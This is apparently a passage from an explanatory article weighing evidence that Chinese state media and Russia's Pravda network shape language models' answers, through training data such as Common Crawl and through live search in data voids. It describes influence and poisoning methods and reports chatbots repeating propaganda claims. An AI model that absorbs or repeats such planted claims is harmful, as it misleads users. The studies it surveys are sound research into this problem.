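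The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. English answers shifted too. This suggested a test for commercial models. If their training data contains a lot of Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

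The fourth study checked this with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared its Chinese and English answers to the same question, translated into a single language so that they could not tell which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer originally written in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from chance.

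With a language model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The control questions show that the models are not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between the languages remained, so the researchers' phrasing had not caused it.

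Neither audit identifies the text responsible. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China on average, whether or not they copy state media. A model might also infer from the language that the user is Chinese and adjust its answer, much as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests did when told the asker's politics.

Censorship is another part of the explanation, but an auditor can't test its effect by removing documents. The Chinese state adds favourable text to the web and also deletes critical text. Retraining without the 3.1 million matching documents would remove the influence of the added text but couldn't restore the deleted text.

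The language gap helps separate the effects of training data from those of a developer's own rules. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. Messing ranked nine newer models and put DeepSeek V4 Pro first for favourability to China in both English and Chinese. A strong lean in both languages fits a deliberate restriction better than it fits the make-up of the Chinese web, although the Llama experiment shows that Chinese text can shift English answers too.

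### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Each country's own media therefore probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models roughly 134 questions per country about its leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language.

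The less free a country's press was, the more the models favoured its government when answering in its language. For countries with the freest press, answers differed little between languages or were slightly more critical in the national language. The result held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English as the reference language. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models were not just more favourable to governments in general. Messing reran the study on current models and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability across 38 countries.

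This rules out an explanation specific to China. But countries with little press freedom also differ from other countries in wealth, how much people publish online, and what people dare to write under their own names. The study can't separate these differences from the effect of state media, and Waight and colleagues describe the study as correlational.

### Influence without planting

Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive and that each result has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative. Their argument is persuasive because an alternative would have to explain the recited phrases, the Llama experiment and the pattern across countries together. The evidence is still weakest on dependence, because nobody has trained a commercial model without this text, and they acknowledge that their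 experiments can't fully replace that comparison.

Even with that link, the case would meet only part of the definition of an implanted opinion. The models do depart from a reasonable comparison, their own answers in English. But 3.1 million documents are too many to be a small slice, and they aren't quite broad evidence either, since much of the text traces back to one publicity department. An auditor would find wide support for the Chinese government by counting documents, but far less by counting original authors.

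The Chinese state media case involves no planting. The state wrote the articles to influence readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on models has so far been unintentional. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their summary for general readers, they write that governments may "inadvertently" shape training data. They worry that governments will now do it on purpose.

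A smaller study in the same paper, of official vaccine schedules in dozens of countries, suggests that public health agencies influence models in a similar way, though few people would call this data poisoning. Any institution may have this effect if it publishes a lot of consistent text on a subject in a language that has little other text about it.

### A network that may be written for machines

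There is more reason to suspect intent in the case of the Pravda network than in that of Chinese state media, but much less evidence of an effect. The network began publishing in April 2022, and VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. VIGINUM traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 across roughly 150 web domains, mostly translations and reposts of material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources.

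DW reports that some sites in the Pravda network have only about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with more than 14 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. Analysts suspect that the sites are really meant to influence AI models, a tactic some call "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

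This evidence is suggestive, but it isn't proof. Dougan's remark shows that someone in Moscow had the idea, not that TigerWeb was acting on it. The low readership could also mean that the campaign wanted human readers and failed to get them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) adds that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### What DFRLab found in the archive

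In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a full directory of its pages, which makes it easy to crawl, though ordinary sites do too.

DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open base model, could recite articles from several influence operations when given the opening sentence.

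| Material | In Common Crawl | Recited by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, since most of it is too recent |
| RT article on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No |
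| Glassbridge, a network of pro-China news sites | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Yes, with their text | Almost word for word, in one case |

The model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles and almost a year before the archive held even 38 of them. The audit therefore provides no evidence about whether Pravda has changed a model's opinions. It didn't measure opinions for the other operations either. A model that can reproduce the RT article may still output, when asked, that the story is false.

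The recitations are decent evidence that the RT article and the press release were in the training data, though perhaps as copies on other sites. The model also recalled the phone numbers of public relations firms linked to Glassbridge, which are harder to guess than political prose, where one sentence often suggests the next. DFRLab reports no comparison with similar articles published after the model's cutoff, which would have shown how much text the model could guess.

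The failure with Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that archived text doesn't always end up in a model's training data, which is true in general. *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, excluded the Pravda network's domains by name. But models can't recite most of what they train on, so Llama may have trained on thousands of these pages and still failed the test. The Glassbridge result is clearer, because Glassbridge's articles load through scripts and their text never entered the archive.

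Some of the audit's claims go beyond this evidence. DFRLab cites the study by Souly and colleagues to say that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of very large models, but that result concerned backdoors, not opinions. DFRLab also expects the archived articles to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses", which is an untested forecast. Finally, it says that only a full retraining can fix a poisoned model, but post-training can weaken or remove some learned preferences.

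Filtering and deduplication for Olmo 3 kept about 3.8% of crawled documents. If Pravda's 40,000 archived English pages survived at the same rate, about 1,500 would be left. Those pages would probably have little effect on a model's overall view of the war in Ukraine, but they might determine its answer about a claim that no other site had covered.

### Chatbots that repeat the claims

The best-known evidence that Pravda influences chatbots comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

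The chatbots repeated claims spread by Pravda 33.5% of the time, only slightly above the rate NewsGuard found for false claims in general. In NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), eleven chatbots repeated false claims about the news 30.9% of the time. The two tests used different claims and slightly different sets of chatbots, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they are close enough that the 33.5% can't be read as the network's own effect. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with similar false claims that Pravda had not published.

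Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, four times from each of two cities, and collected 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three dealt with well-known claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five repeated obscure details from Pravda articles.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 disputed the claim or called it unverified, and only four used the citation to support it. No answer about the three well-known claims cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a *data void*, a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly poor ones.

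They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules. Both complaints are fair, and the second means nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from the choice of questions. The choice of chatbots probably matters too, since NewsGuard tested six that the critics did not.

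Alyukov and colleagues' argument against grooming is weaker than their figures. They reason that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite Pravda in response to many kinds of question. But planted text should have the most effect in a data void, where there is little other text. They accept that a campaign could target such gaps. They doubt that Pravda does, because it reposts pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, but a campaign can fill a gap without aiming at it.

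Their explanation also doesn't account for most of the errors. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. Those answers may have come from pages it didn't cite, from its training data or from guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues can't fully rule out guesswork, but they think it's unlikely because different chatbots made the same mistakes.

Neither side tested the chatbots with web search turned off. Sadeghi and Blachez describe Pravda as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. A citation shows what a chatbot found when it searched, but it is very weak evidence of what its model learned in training.

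### Newer tests

Later studies have found more propaganda in chatbots' answers, but they also concern live search.

| Source | What was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) | Three chatbots on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and on Taiwan, late 2025 | 57% of answers cited state-aligned media |
| InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), on a study by the think tank Demos | 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one Russian propaganda group | About one in six supported the claims, and 52% rejected them |
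| GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% of answers repeated contested or false claims |

These percentages measure different things. The 57% includes any citation of a state-aligned outlet, a category in which FDD includes Al Jazeera, and every prompt contained an instruction to cite sources. The figures of about 70% come from topics that GDI chose because mainstream sources had hardly covered them, so those figures are a worst case.

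One result suggests that data voids are not the whole explanation. FDD found Pravda or the Russian state agency TASS among the citations for 20% of its neutrally worded questions about Ukraine. When asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search for the same question. Many news organisations report on casualties, so a lack of other sources can't be the reason. Paywalls may be part of the reason, because many large news sites block AI crawlers and state media usually don't.

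None of this shows an opinion in a model's weights. A researcher could look for one by taking an open model trained on web pages from 2025 or later and asking it, with search off, about claims that appear only on Pravda's sites, mixed with equally plausible false claims that Pravda never published. If the model accepted Pravda's claims more often, its training data would be the likely source. The claims would have to be exclusive to Pravda because the network copies so much from RT and other outlets, and a model could learn the copied claims without training on a Pravda page.
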